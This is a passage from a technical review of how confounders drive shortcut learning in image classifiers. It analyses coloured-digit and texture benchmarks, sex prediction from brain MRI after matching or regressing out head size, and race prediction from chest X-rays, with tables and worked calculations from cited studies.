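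Neither EB1 nor EB2 contains any counterexamples, and neither of the 2018 papers trained networks at strengths between these sets and natural data. The number of counterexamples that a network needs is better known for handwritten digits. Barbano and colleagues list results for ten digits, each with its own background colour in most of the training images. In the test images, colour gives no information about the digit. With 60,000 training images, the shares correspond to these numbers of counterexamples:

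| Training images with the usual colour | Counterexamples | Accuracy on test digits |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 60 | 10.4% |
| 99.7% | 180 | 33.4% |
| 99.5% | 300 | 72.1% |
| 99.0% | 600 | 89.1% |

With 60 counterexamples, the network does no better than chance. With 600, it recognises most digits, even though colour still nearly always predicts the right digit in training. Barbano and colleagues found that networks rely on colour mostly in the early passes through the data and can rely on it less later if the link between colour and digit is not too strong.

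The total number of images matters as well as the share of counterexamples. In another test with coloured digits, *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) kept the strength of the link fixed and increased the training set from 500 to 2,000 images. On data with a changed link, an ordinarily trained network's accuracy rose from 69% to 90%. A network that saw only grey images, and so could not use colour, improved from 82% to 93%, so the gap shrank from 13 points to 3.

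Real faces can remain hard to classify even when counterexamples exist. In Barbano and colleagues' comparison, an ordinary network that predicted heavy make-up in the celebrity photographs was right for only 34% of the faces that broke the usual pattern of make-up and gender.

### Pretrained vision models

Most image classifiers are now pretrained on a large collection of pictures, which can change which features are easy to extract. Kim and colleagues trained their ImageNet-based network on bright dogs and dark cats, then tested it on dark dogs and bright cats. It was 75% accurate, well above the 60% it reached for gender on faces that reversed the age skew. Hermann and colleagues found that pretraining helped with pictures of birds, though the background still influenced the answers. Lim and colleagues also used a pretrained network, which they trained to recognise blond hair, but its answers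 on the test faces matched the shortcut labels better than the true ones.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, tested larger models, including DINOv2 and OpenCLIP. They laid a faint texture over photographs of ten kinds of object and varied how often the texture matched the object. They kept the models fixed and trained only a simple classifier on their features. The results below are averages over six pretrained models and the raw pixels, on images where the texture pointed to the wrong object:

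| Texture matches object in training | Classifier names the object | Classifier follows the texture |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (no link) | 57% | 5% |
| 50% | 51% | 18% |
| 75% | 45% | 29% |
| 100% | 11% | 86% |

Most of the loss comes between 75% and 100%, which fits the large effect of a few counterexamples in the digit experiments. A more available texture also had more influence. When texture and object always matched in training, the classifier followed the texture in 60% of conflicts at the faintest overlay and 90% at the strongest. A stronger overlay also hides more of the object, but that alone would not make the classifier choose the object that the texture indicates.

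Pretrained features therefore reduce the problem but don't remove it, at least for textures. Age may behave differently because it is part of the face, not an overlay. The order of the training data may also matter. Park and colleagues trained two smaller networks from scratch on images with no link between texture and object, then continued training on images where the two always matched. After one pass through the new images, accuracy on images where texture and object conflicted fell from 31% to 5%, and after 48 passes it was zero.

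## Sex prediction from brain scans after matching for head size

Men have larger heads than women on average, so a classifier that predicts sex from brain scans can do well by detecting head size alone. In the ultrasound and face experiments, researchers had to create a strong link between target and confounder. Sex and head size are already strongly linked in ordinary data, so here researchers try to remove the link by matching men and women for head size.

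The usual measure of head size is total intracranial volume, the volume inside the skull. *Classifying sex with volume-matched brain MRI* (Ebel, Domin and colleagues, 2023) used scans of 3,298 people from the Study of Health in Pomerania (SHIP), a population study in north-eastern Germany. Intracranial volume averaged 1,609 ml in men and 1,406 ml in women. Labelling everyone below 1,530 ml female and everyone else male was 82.2% accurate. If the rule is about equally accurate for both sexes, that accuracy corresponds to a confounder strength b of about 0.82, compared with 0.53 for race and sex at Cedars-Sinai.

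Head size differs between the sexes, so a classifier can rely on it without harm if the only aim is to identify a person's sex. This reliance is a problem when researchers take a high score as evidence that men's and women's brains are organised differently. The 2021 review *Sex is a defining feature of neuroimaging phenotypes in major brain disorders* recommends moving beyond correcting for head size and treating it as a possible explanation for differences between the sexes.

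### Matching in steps of 10 ml

Ebel and colleagues sorted people into groups by head size in steps of 10 ml. Within each group they kept everyone of the rarer sex and randomly chose an equal number of the other sex. For example, a group of 30 women and 12 men would have contributed 12 of each. A man and a woman in the same group differ in head size by at most 10 ml, while the average gap between the sexes was 203 ml. A single cut-off, like the age of 65 in the ultrasound sweeps, matches a continuous confounder only roughly. The matched set had 1,166 scans, 35% of the original number.

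Each scan was a grid of about 1.7 million numbers giving the local volume of grey matter. The team trained a logistic regression, with one weight per number, and a small neural network. Because a smaller training set can lower accuracy by itself, they also trained both models on 25 random, unmatched subsets of 1,166 scans each and averaged the results. The ultrasound researchers did not run this control when they concluded that matching had caused a fall from 0.59 to 0.57.

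They tested the models on held-out SHIP scans, selected in the same way as the training scans, and on 399 unmatched scans of young adults from the Human Connectome Project (HCP) in the US. The accuracies were:

| Training scans | Logistic regression, SHIP | Neural network, SHIP | Logistic regression, HCP | Neural network, HCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,298 | 95.78% | 91.40% | 91.88% | 85.17% |
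| 1,166, matched | 92.71% | 88.06% | 84.65% | 76.37% |
| 1,166, random | 92.17% | 87.32% | 87.69% | 80.50% |

On the SHIP scans, the smaller training set accounts for the whole loss of accuracy. Both models did slightly better with matched scans than with random ones. When the team cut the random subset to 347 scans, the logistic regression's accuracy fell to 86%.

Sample size explains only part of the loss on the HCP scans. The logistic regression lost 7.2 points with matched training and 4.2 with random training. The other 3 points were probably lost because the model trained on matched data made less use of head size, which still helps to predict sex in this unmatched cohort. The matched training set also contained few very large or very small heads, which may have made the HCP scans harder to classify.

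Matching might have had a larger effect on raw scans. The team's software had already fitted each brain to a common template, and the team had rescaled the numbers in each image to the same average and spread. But these steps did not remove all information about size. Among people of the same sex, the logistic regression trained on all the scans still tended to give smaller brains a more "female" score. The correlation between brain size and this score was −0.35 for women and −0.31 for men. After training on matched scans, the correlations were weak and in the opposite direction (0.07 and 0.16).

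This trace of head size can't have helped much with the SHIP scans. Adding the actual head size would have raised the matched model's accuracy from 92.7% to about 95.5%, by the rule for combining independent signals. The models trained on random subsets showed no such gain.

Information about sex was spread widely across the brain. The logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.95 on matched scans when trained on the cerebellum alone, but leaving out the cerebellum, or any other single region, made little difference. One of the paper's authors, a neurologist with long experience of MRI research, identified the sex correctly in 62 of 100 SHIP scans, compared with 94 for the logistic regression. Head size was visible in the original scans he saw, yet he did worse than the simple size rule would be expected to do.

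### Training on one set and testing on the other

Wiersch, Hamdan and colleagues (2023), in *Accurate sex prediction of cisgender and transgender individuals without brain size bias*, drew two samples of 1,614 people each from ten existing collections of scans. In one, they paired each woman with a man from the same site whose age was within a year of hers. In the other, his head size also had to be within 3% of hers. They trained a classifier of the same type on 1,292 people from each sample, then tested both classifiers on the remaining 322 people from each.

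| Training data | Tested on unmatched heads | Tested on matched heads |
|---|---|---|
| Unmatched | 96.89% | 79.19% |
| Matched | 86.65% | 92.55% |

- **Unmatched training, unmatched test (96.89%).** Head size is a good guide to sex in both sets, so the classifier benefits from using it.
- **Unmatched training, matched test (79.19%).** Head size no longer indicates sex, and the classifier mislabels many men with small heads and women with large ones. It is still well above chance, so it had also learned something besides size.
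- **Matched training, unmatched test (86.65%).** The classifier could not learn to use head size, so it gains nothing from the size difference in the test data. It also has to classify heads larger and smaller than most of those it was trained on.
- **Matched training, matched test (92.55%).** The classifier uses other differences between the sexes, and the test heads resemble the training heads.

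The second column compares two classifiers on the same 322 people. Matching the training data for head size raised accuracy by 13 points, or 43 more people classified correctly. The scans therefore contained much more information about sex that was unrelated to head size than the classifier trained on unmatched data had learned to use. Matching only the test data would have underestimated how much they contained.

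The unmatched sample probably exaggerates the normal influence of head size. Its test statistic (t = −61, with 807 people of each sex) implies that men's and women's average head sizes were about 3 standard deviations apart, although Wiersch and colleagues describe the distribution as natural. With that gap, head size alone would classify about 93% of people correctly. In SHIP, the size rule was 82.2% accurate, which implies a gap of about 1.85. The gap was probably larger in the unmatched sample because it was drawn from the same pool as the matched sample, with no overlap. If the matched sample took many of the men with small heads and women with large heads, few were left for the unmatched sample.

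The team was mainly interested in transgender people. An earlier study had trained a classifier on cisgender people and found that it correctly identified the sex assigned at birth of only 61.5% of transgender people, compared with more than 93% of cisgender people. Some researchers took such results as a sign that transgender people's brains differ from those typical of their sex assigned at birth. A classifier that relies on size could produce the same result if transgender people's head sizes fell between the averages for cisgender men and women. The classifier trained on people matched for head size was about equally accurate for both groups, at 90 to 93%. This doesn't fully test the head-size explanation, because the transgender people in the team's study had head sizes typical of their sex assigned at birth, and even the size-dependent classifier identified at least 93% of them correctly.

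### Why confound regression lowers accuracy so much

Confound regression keeps all the scans and changes the inputs instead. For each input feature, researchers fit a line that predicts the feature from head size and keep only the difference between the actual and predicted values. Wiersch and colleagues also tried this, with very different results:

| Training data | Tested on unmatched heads | Tested on matched heads |
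|---|---|---|
| Unmatched, with regression | 61.80% | 72.98% |
| Matched, with regression | 85.71% | 92.55% |

Regressing out head size can remove sex differences that are not due to head size. Suppose a brain region is 1 ml larger in men than in women with the same head size. Men mostly have larger heads than women, so when researchers fit one line to both sexes, the extra 1 ml makes the line steeper. Part of the 1 ml difference then looks like an effect of head size and is removed.

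The size of the error follows from the formula for a fitted line. Let S be sex, coded 0 or 1, T head size, and g the difference between the sexes at equal head size. If S is left out of the regression, the slope is too steep by g × Cov(S,T)/Var(T). The average gap in head size between the sexes is Cov(S,T)/Var(S). Multiplying the two gives g × r², where r is the correlation between sex and head size. This is the part that regression wrongly removes, so what remains is:

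**remaining difference = g × (1 − r²)**

With equal numbers of men and women whose average head sizes are d standard deviations apart, r², the squared correlation between sex and head size, is d²/(d² + 4). Regressing out head size would therefore remove 46% of a sex difference unrelated to head size in SHIP, where d is about 1.85, and 69% in Wiersch and colleagues' unmatched sample, where d is about 3. In the matched sample r is close to zero, so regression removes almost nothing, which explains why it did not change the 92.55% result.

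The same calculation roughly predicts the lowest accuracy, 61.80%. An accuracy of 92.55% corresponds to a gap of 2.89 standard deviations between the sexes' scores. Regression on the unmatched sample would shrink this gap to 0.89. It would also increase the spread within each sex by about a fifth, because it subtracts too much from people with large heads and too little from people with small ones. The resulting accuracy would be about 64%. For test subjects matched for head size, the calculation gives about 88%, well above the measured 72.98%, perhaps because a classifier learns less from features in which the sex difference is so small.

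The regression model's errors also suggest that the correction went too far. Wiersch and colleagues found no sign of the usual bias, in which models tend to label people with large heads male. In the test sample that was not matched for head size, women whom the model labelled female had significantly larger heads than women it labelled male, and men labelled male had smaller heads than men labelled female. The model had the opposite bias, as one would expect if regression subtracted too much from people with large heads.

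Weber, Teplin and colleagues (2022), in *Confounds in neuroimaging*, used several kinds of brain scan from the Human Connectome Project to predict people's grip strength. The scans explained between 11% and 54% of its variation, but at most 7.5% after correction for sex, so they contained little information about strength beyond the fact that men are stronger. Yet regressing grip strength out of the brain features lowered the accuracy of sex prediction from 68–93% to 57–69%. The regression must have removed mostly information about sex itself.

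### Four ways to correct for size

Sanchis-Segura, Ibañez-Gual and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of different intracranial volume correction methods on univariate sex differences*, compared four corrections on scans of 444 men and 444 women from the Human Connectome Project. They measured the grey matter in 116 brain regions and trained 12 kinds of classifier on the results. The corrections were:

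- **Scaling:** software stretches or shrinks every brain to the same overall size.
- **Proportions:** divide each region's volume by head size.
- **Power-corrected proportions:** divide it by head size raised to a power, which the researchers estimate separately for each region.
- **Residuals:** subtract the part of the volume that a fitted line predicts from head size, as in confound regression.

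Dividing a region's size by head size overcorrects because many regions grow more slowly than the head. If a region grows with the 0.7th power of head size, a 14% larger head has a region about 10% larger, so the region's proportion of the head is about 4% smaller. After this division, 104 of the 107 regions with a clear sex difference were larger in women, whereas all 116 were larger in men before any correction. A classifier can still learn about head size from this reversed pattern.

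Average accuracy on held-out scans was above 80% when the input was uncorrected volumes, volumes corrected by scaling or proportions, or head size alone. Accuracy was about 60% with power-corrected proportions or residuals, which left no linear relationship with head size. The team concluded that differences in overall size account for most of the sex differences in grey matter volume. Ebel and colleagues cite a follow-up from the same group in which accuracy fell from 87.7% to 66% after the power correction.

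The excessive subtraction explains part of the conflict with the matched results. In the Human Connectome sample, men's and women's average head sizes differed by 1.86 standard deviations. By the same calculation as before, using residuals would reduce an accuracy of 92.7% to about 73%. The rest of the gap may come from the small training set of 622 people and from the inputs, 116 regional totals that contain much less detail than Ebel and colleagues' grid.

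A classifier can be accurate even when the differences in individual regions are small. After proper correction, the differences that Sanchis-Segura and colleagues found in both of their samples averaged about 0.12 standard deviations. If 116 such differences were independent, they would together classify 74% of people correctly. Real regions are not independent, but a classifier with finer measurements can combine many more differences.

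### Does matching make the task too easy?

Some researchers argue that matching itself distorts the results. In *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (2018; journal version 2019), Snoek, Miletić and Scholte also predicted sex from brain scans, with brain size as the confounder. They found that selecting a balanced subset gave higher scores than expected. Using simulations, they traced this to the selection, which tended to discard people the classifier would have misclassified. Controlling for brain size by regression gave lower scores than expected, sometimes below chance.

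The low scores disappeared when Snoek and colleagues fitted the regression in each round of cross-validation, using only that round's training data. Fitting it once to all the data lets information about people in the test set influence the correction. Snoek and colleagues concluded that, of the methods they tested, only regression within each round controlled appropriately for confounders.

Fitting the regression line on training data alone does not settle the dispute in favour of regression. It prevents information from leaking between training and test sets, but the line still absorbs part of the sex difference. Wiersch and colleagues followed the same rule and still got 61.80%. Sanchis-Segura and colleagues have better evidence for regression from an earlier study, in which sex differences in individual regions after regression closely resembled those in men and women matched for head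 size. However, small errors in many regions could add up when a classifier combines them.

Classifiers trained on matched heads reached 86.65% accuracy on Wiersch and colleagues' test set and 84.65% on Ebel and colleagues' HCP scans. Neither test set was selected by matching, so favourable selection through matching cannot have inflated these scores. They are somewhat below the 92 to 93% on matched test heads but far above the 60 to 66% after regression or the power correction. Overall head size therefore does not explain most of the accuracy of sex prediction from detailed scans, although the exact share that remains is uncertain.

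Matching has other drawbacks. Weber and colleagues point out that it discards extreme cases and narrows the range of the training data. The men who remain have relatively small heads and the women relatively large ones, so neither group represents its sex as a whole. Matching also controls only for the matched attribute. Ebel and colleagues mention, for example, that physical fitness is correlated with sex in SHIP and, within each sex, with grey matter volumes.

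The best way to control for a confounder may depend on how much data researchers can spare. Rane, de Man and colleagues (2022), in *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse*, had to control for sex and recruitment site. Nonlinear models could in some cases still detect these confounders after regression, so regression can remove too little as well as too much. Discarding people to balance the groups removed 100 to 250 training cases, and the prediction of alcohol misuse was no longer significantly better than chance. The team instead repeated cases from the smaller groups, in the training data only.

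### Puberty as a confounder in adolescents

Adolescent girls are usually further into puberty than boys of the same age, so a classifier could use signs of puberty to predict sex. *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications* (Zhao, Adeli and Pohl, 2020) studied this in brain scans of 334 boys and 340 girls aged 12 to 21. The average puberty score was 2.86 for boys and 3.41 for girls. Judging by the averages and spread of the scores, puberty score alone would correctly predict sex for only about two thirds of the adolescents, so it is a weaker confounder than head size in adults.

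An ordinary network was 90.3% accurate on all the adolescents and, without retraining, 87.3% accurate on a subset of 200 boys and 200 girls with the same distribution of puberty scores. It was least accurate for adolescents in early puberty, misclassifying many girls in that group as boys.

They then made the network unlearn puberty, much as Alvi and colleagues had made face classifiers unlearn age. The part of the network that predicts the puberty score learned from both sexes together, from girls only or from boys only:

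| Network | All adolescents | Matched on puberty | Early puberty | Late puberty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.3% | 87.3% | 79.5% | 90.6% |
| Unlearned puberty, both sexes | 83.0% | 83.3% | 74.1% | 87.3% |
| Unlearned puberty, girls only | 85.2% | 84.3% | 78.2% | 89.0% |
| Unlearned puberty, boys only | 88.8% | 88.5% | 87.8% | 93.0% |

Training on both sexes has the same flaw as fitting one regression line to men and women. Any feature that reveals sex also helps predict the puberty score, so the network loses information about both sex and puberty. Within one sex, a feature can predict the score only if it is related to puberty itself. This doesn't explain why the version trained on girls did worse than the one trained on boys. The team compared all the versions on the same adolescents, so the best one's advantage may be partly luck. Matching on puberty also left a difference in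 head size between the sexes, which may have helped all four networks.

*Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization* (2025) studied the same problem in scans from a large US study of child development. Its method, which adjusts the features inside the network during training, greatly reduced their correlation with puberty scores, with a modest loss of accuracy. The ordinary network used the cerebellum, the region that puberty affected most in these data, but the adjusted network did not. The adjustment may also have removed useful information, since the cerebellum alone predicted sex well in Ebel and colleagues' matched adults.

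### Matching the test data without retraining

A study of voice recordings shows how hard it can be to compare matching with retraining when there are few participants. In *Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening*, Shukla, Naliyatthaliyazchayil and colleagues (2026) trained a large audio model to recognise Parkinson's disease, with age as the confounder. The 106 patients were 72 years old on average, and the 147 controls were 45. Age alone predicted the disease with an AUC of 0.875, compared with 0.843 for the audio model.

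| Training data | Test data | People tested | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | All ages | 252 | 0.843 |
| All ages | Ages 60–80 | 129 | 0.787 |
| Ages 60–80 | Ages 60–80 | 129 | 0.798 |
| All ages | Ages 60–80, US only | 84 | 0.726 |
| All ages | US pairs matched on age and sex | 56 | 0.760 |

The model reached an AUC of 0.760 on the matched pairs without retraining, and 0.798 after retraining on people aged 60 to 80. The two tests used different people, so the difference of 0.038 does not measure the benefit of retraining. The retrained model's test data included Canadians, all of whom had Parkinson's disease, so any feature that identified Canadian recordings could have raised its AUC.

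On the same 129 people, retraining the voice model raised its AUC from 0.787 to only 0.798. Matching the training data in Wiersch and colleagues' brain-scan study raised accuracy much more, by 13 percentage points. The voice model may have relied less on the confounder, or the smaller training set may have cancelled out some of the benefit. The retrained model's 95% confidence interval, 0.71 to 0.88, is too wide to distinguish these explanations. Shukla and colleagues consider 0.726, from Americans aged 60 to 80, the least confounded estimate.

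### How recent sex classifiers handle head size

Researchers still handle head size in different ways. *Mitigating MRI Domain Shift in Sex Classification* (2025) warns that models can easily learn to rely on overall brain size unless researchers design their datasets carefully. Among several recent studies, *Longitudinal development of sex differences in the limbic system* has the most thorough control. It matched 1,132 young people aged 8 to 22 on head size, age and image quality, then regressed head size out of the brain features. Its whole-brain classifier had an AUC of 0.82. This is well below the 0.978 that Ebel and colleagues reached with matched adults, but the participants were younger and the model used only 493 brain measurements.

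Toews, Vázquez Romaguera and colleagues (2025), in *Representative scale-invariant characteristics of male and female brains in magnetic resonance images*, instead used software that finds distinctive local patterns in a scan and adjusts each for its own size before comparing it with patterns in other brains. The software predicted sex with 91.9% accuracy in 422 young adults. This supports the high scores after matching, but some trace of head size may remain despite the adjustment, for example in which patterns the software finds.

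Other studies rely on fitting all scans to a standard template, which can equalise the overall size of the brains. *Enduring prenatal androgen effects on the female brain* did this with a classifier trained on 528 people. However, the classifiers of Ebel and colleagues and of Wiersch and colleagues still picked up head size from scans that had been through similar steps.

Juglan, Ligero and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable and explainable deep learning for brain MRI*, likewise fitted scans to a template and describe no matching or regression for head size. They trained networks on 34,918 people from the UK Biobank. The network that performed best on outside data had an AUC of almost exactly 1 on scans from another UK Biobank centre, but 0.91, 0.85 and 0.87 on three outside collections. In SHIP, where the simple size rule was 82.2% accurate, head size alone would have an AUC of about 0.90.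 The outside scores are therefore no evidence that the network uses anything beyond head size, although its near-perfect score within the UK Biobank is too high for head size alone to explain.

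## Whether confounders explain race prediction from chest X-rays

In heart ultrasound, networks could barely predict race once researchers had matched the patients on sex or age. Chest X-rays are a harder case for anyone who suspects confounders. Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to recognise Asian, Black and White patients in X-rays from three US sources: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford and a collection from Emory University in Atlanta. They tested each network on its own source and on the other two:

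| Trained on | Tested on | Asian (AUC) | Black (AUC) | White (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | MIMIC | 0.986 | 0.982 | 0.981 |
| MIMIC | CheXpert | 0.947 | 0.962 | 0.948 |
| MIMIC | Emory | 0.914 | 0.983 | 0.975 |
| CheXpert | CheXpert | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| CheXpert | MIMIC | 0.974 | 0.955 | 0.956 |
| CheXpert | Emory | 0.915 | 0.968 | 0.954 |
| Emory | Emory | 0.969 | 0.992 | 0.988 |
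| Emory | MIMIC | 0.966 | 0.970 | 0.964 |
| Emory | CheXpert | 0.949 | 0.973 | 0.947 |

The external scores run from 0.91 to 0.98. The range in the article's abstract, 0.91 to 0.99, fits all nine rows together. A quirk of one hospital, such as an unusual scanner, can't explain scores this high at two others, but a confounder that all three hospitals share still could.

### Predicting race without the image

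The team measured how well several suspected confounders predict race without any image:

| Information used | Source | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index (BMI) | CheXpert | 0.55 |
| Whether the record includes a BMI | CheXpert | 0.52 |
| 14 labels for diagnoses and devices | CheXpert | up to 0.57 |
| 14 labels for diagnoses and devices | MIMIC | up to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and build together | Emory | 0.65 |

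A logistic regression scored 0.65, and two more flexible models scored 0.64. Networks given the images scored above 0.95 on the same task.

Age may be the strongest of these confounders. *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (Burns, Zaiman and colleagues, 2023) lists an average age of 54.5 for Black patients and 62.5 for White patients in MIMIC, with a standard deviation of about 18 years in each group. If ages roughly follow a bell curve, exact age alone would separate the two groups with an AUC of about 0.62. Black patients were also younger in the X-rays that Burns and colleagues collected at Emory, so a network that learned to use age at one hospital could also use it at the other.

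Under the rule for combining independent signals, a predictor with an AUC of 0.65 accounts for only about 5% of the squared separation corresponding to an AUC of 0.95. Removing it would lower the AUC from 0.95 to about 0.945. In ultrasound, by contrast, a list of diagnoses predicted race with an AUC of 0.62, slightly better than the single-view networks did from the videos.

Gichoya and colleagues conclude from these checks in their abstract that race detection "is not due to proxies". They are more careful in their discussion, where they allow that a combination of these and other features may be partly responsible. This second position fits the evidence better because the records are crude. For example, a yes-or-no label for an enlarged heart doesn't record the heart's size, which a network can detect from the X-ray.

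### Testing within groups and sweeping the training data

The team also looked at patients who were alike on one confounder. Their preprint, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), has the detailed results:

| Patients | Source | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Each of four BMI groups | MIMIC | 0.89–0.98 |
| Each of four BMI groups | Emory | 0.92–0.99 |
| Each of four age groups from 20 upwards | MIMIC | 0.90–0.96 |
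| Men only | MIMIC | 0.91–0.94 |
| Women only | MIMIC | 0.95 |

On all MIMIC patients, the same type of network scored 0.93 to 0.94.

Suppose a network has learned to treat youth as a sign that a patient is Black. Among patients aged 60 to 80, the race groups differ much less in age, so age can add little to the AUC, and the remaining score comes mostly from something else. Testing within groups like this one therefore measures how much a confounder contributes at the strength it has in an ordinary hospital. A training sweep doesn't measure this directly, because most of its training sets are more skewed than any hospital's patients.

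A sweep, unlike tests within groups, can show whether a network would use the confounder if it became more informative. A test on women alone, for example, can't show what the network would do with data in which most Black patients were women. A sweep also retrains the network. This matters when scores within groups are low, because the network may not have used other information, as happened with the brain-scan classifier trained on unmatched heads. High scores, like those for X-rays, don't have this ambiguity. Banerjee and colleagues also retrained the network within each BMI group in MIMIC, but at Emory they only tested it within each group.

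The groups are wide, however. The top BMI group includes everyone above 30, and the age groups span 20 years, so the races can still differ in BMI or age within a group. Each test also controls for only one confounder.

### One strong confounder or many weak ones

How large would a confounder have to be to produce such scores alone? Take one with two values, such as two types of X-ray machine, and suppose that a network can tell them apart with an AUC of 0.99. The formula for a network that detects only the confounder gives

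**0.95 = 0.5 + gap × (0.99 − 0.5)**

so the gap is 0.45/0.49, or about 92 percentage points. For example, one machine would have to take 96% of the X-rays of Black patients and 4% of the others. Known differences are far smaller:

| Confounder | Black patients' X-rays | White patients' X-rays | Gap in points | AUC for race with perfect detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient is female (MIMIC) | 58.1% | 43.5% | 14.6 | 0.573 |
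| Front-to-back view | 68.9% | 75.9% | 7.0 | 0.535 |

The first row follows from the training counts that Banerjee and colleagues list. The second row comes from *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023). In a front-to-back view, the X-rays enter through the chest. Staff often take this view at the bedside, when the patient is too ill to stand.

A continuous confounder would have to differ between the groups by 2.3 standard deviations to give an AUC of 0.95. Head size differed by less than that between men and women in the German population study, about 1.85 standard deviations.

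Many weak confounders could add up to the same score. If each is worth an AUC of 0.60, follows a normal distribution and is independent of the others within each race group, the number required is

**(Φ⁻¹(0.95) / Φ⁻¹(0.60))² = (1.645 / 0.253)² ≈ 42**

An AUC of 0.98 would require 66. Age, sex, disease and build together, at 0.65, are worth only 2.3 of them.

Independence is a generous assumption, because older patients have more illnesses and sicker patients have more X-rays at the bedside. If every pair of confounders had a correlation of 0.1 within each group, and all of them differed between groups in the same direction, 42 of them would give an AUC of about 0.77, and adding more could not raise it above 0.79. This is not a proof, because other patterns of correlation could help a network. But for many small confounders to explain race prediction, they would have to be nearly unrelated,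 and the ones that researchers have measured overlap.

### Would inconsistent labels rule out such scores?

*Non-Causal Inference*, an essay by the ultrasound group, argues that an AUC of 0.99 must come from shortcuts because race labels are inconsistent. It cites the British government's finding, from linked census and health records, that some people had identified themselves differently on different forms.

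How far inconsistent labels limit the AUC depends on how many of them are wrong. Imagine a classifier that ranks patients perfectly by the race they would most consistently report. Let e₁ be the share of wrong labels among patients recorded as Black, and e₀ the share among all the others. If the errors have nothing to do with the image, the classifier's measured AUC is

**1 − (e₁ + e₀)/2**

| Measured AUC | Largest possible e₁ + e₀ |
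|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10% |
| 0.97 | 6% |
| 0.983 | 3.4% |
| 0.99 | 2% |

The essay's argument works only if the two shares of wrong labels add up to more than about 2%. The essay gives no error rate, and inconsistency between a census and a health record, or between Britain and the US, is weak evidence of how often one American hospital records a patient as Black who would usually report another race.

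Gichoya and colleagues probably also removed many patients whose recorded race was doubtful. They used only patients recorded as Asian, Black or White, and left out Hispanic patients. Race was unknown for 7.5% of patients at Emory, 15% in MIMIC and 28% in CheXpert. People who report their race differently from form to form may well be common among the excluded patients. The scores therefore apply to a selected population and could be lower for the patients left out.

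Random label errors also limit classifiers that use shortcuts, so a shortcut could beat the limit only if it predicted the errors. The external tests make this unlikely. The network trained in Boston had an AUC of 0.983 for Black patients at Emory, and it could not have learned the recording habits of clinics in Atlanta. The race labels at Emory must therefore be fairly consistent with something visible in the X-rays. We cannot tell from the argument about label errors whether that is anatomy, illness or the way staff take the picture.

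### Differences in illness

The essay also suggests that networks detect differences in age and illness instead of race. Black patients are younger than White patients in MIMIC and at Cedars-Sinai, though the essay assumes they are older. The scores within age groups also limit how much age can explain.

Illness needs a closer look because the labels record it so crudely. The 14 MIMIC labels predict race with an AUC of at most 0.61. For illness alone to produce an AUC of 0.95, a network would have to detect differences between the race groups nearly six times as large, in standard deviations, as those in the labels. Information about severity would probably improve the prediction, but a gain this large is hard to believe.

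A more direct test used X-rays labelled as having no finding. The team trained a network on 35,307 such images from MIMIC and tested it on another 18,362. The AUCs were between 0.91 and 0.95 for all three groups, about the same as on the full data. (The preprint and the article disagree about which set of figures belongs to which data, but no group's score differs by more than about 0.03 between the sets.) Diseases that a radiologist would report are very unlikely to be the main cue in these images. The images might still contain missed diagnoses or milder signs, such as a heart near the upper end of the normal range.

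However, Gichoya and colleagues' summary of experiments lists an AUC of 0.75 for Black patients after training on a MIMIC set with equal disease distribution. Taken at face value, this result means that matching on disease removed much of the network's ability to recognise race. It is the closest they came to testing the matched end of a sweep of confounder strength, but the main text does not discuss it.

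The labels themselves can't account for such a fall, because removing an independent signal with an AUC of 0.61 would lower an AUC of 0.94 only to about 0.937. If the network had relied on severity instead, its score should also have fallen on images without findings, but it didn't. Matching on many labels discards many patients, so a smaller training set is a more likely cause, as in the microscope study of breast tissue.

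### How staff take and process the X-ray

The remaining possible confounders come from how the X-ray is taken and processed. They include the machine, the tube voltage, the exposure, the patient's position and the software that turns the raw signal into an image. These factors may differ between race groups if the groups visit different hospitals or wards, or if staff adjust the machine to a patient's build.

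William Lotter studied such settings in a 2024 article in *Nature Communications*. Sutariya and Petersen (2026) write in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* that he found technical parameters such as the view to be major contributors to race detection. According to the title of Lotter's article, addressing them reduces underdiagnosis. A setting can strongly influence a network's race scores and still explain little of its AUC. With a gap of 7 points, like the one in the table above, a network that recognized the view perfectly would reach an AUC of only 0.535 from the view alone. The gap in a data set would have to be much wider for the view to contribute much more.

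Burns and colleagues tested whether race can be predicted from the brightness of an X-ray without any anatomy. They discarded each picture and kept only the share of pixels at each of 255 grey levels, using 298,827 X-rays from MIMIC and three academic health centres. Their best reported AUC for separating Black patients from all others was 0.77, from a model that combines many decision trees.

The tree model's reported AUC may be a mistake. The article gives the same model an accuracy of 68.5%, but about three quarters of the X-rays were of patients who were not Black, so answering "not Black" every time would have been more accurate. A neural network trained on the same data had nearly the same two figures the other way round, with an accuracy of 77.0% and an AUC of 0.684. If the tree model's accuracy and AUC were swapped, its actual AUC was about 0.69.

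Pooling hospitals probably raised even this lower score. The tree models reached only 0.60 on MIMIC alone and 0.66 on the other centres together. MIMIC supplied about 46% of the X-rays of Black patients and 72% of the rest, so recognising MIMIC's grey levels helps to predict race. The pair-counting method used for the pneumonia networks gives an expected AUC of 0.69 for a model that recognises MIMIC X-rays perfectly but otherwise predicts race no better than the tree models did on MIMIC and the other centres separately. This is a clear case of a confounder in the images, but it concerns the scores from pixel counts, not the much higher scores from whole X-rays.

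The same article has stronger evidence about whole X-rays. Burns and colleagues took 72,188 images from Emory, all from one model of machine, and retrained networks on subsets in which they also fixed the voltage, limited the exposure to a narrow range, or did both. This changed the training data and not the pictures. The AUC for race was 0.99 every time:

| Held constant | X-rays | AUC, whole image | AUC, grey levels only |
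|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 72,188 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Machine and exposure | 70,410 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Machine and voltage | 26,925 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| All three | 26,387 | 0.99 | 0.62 |

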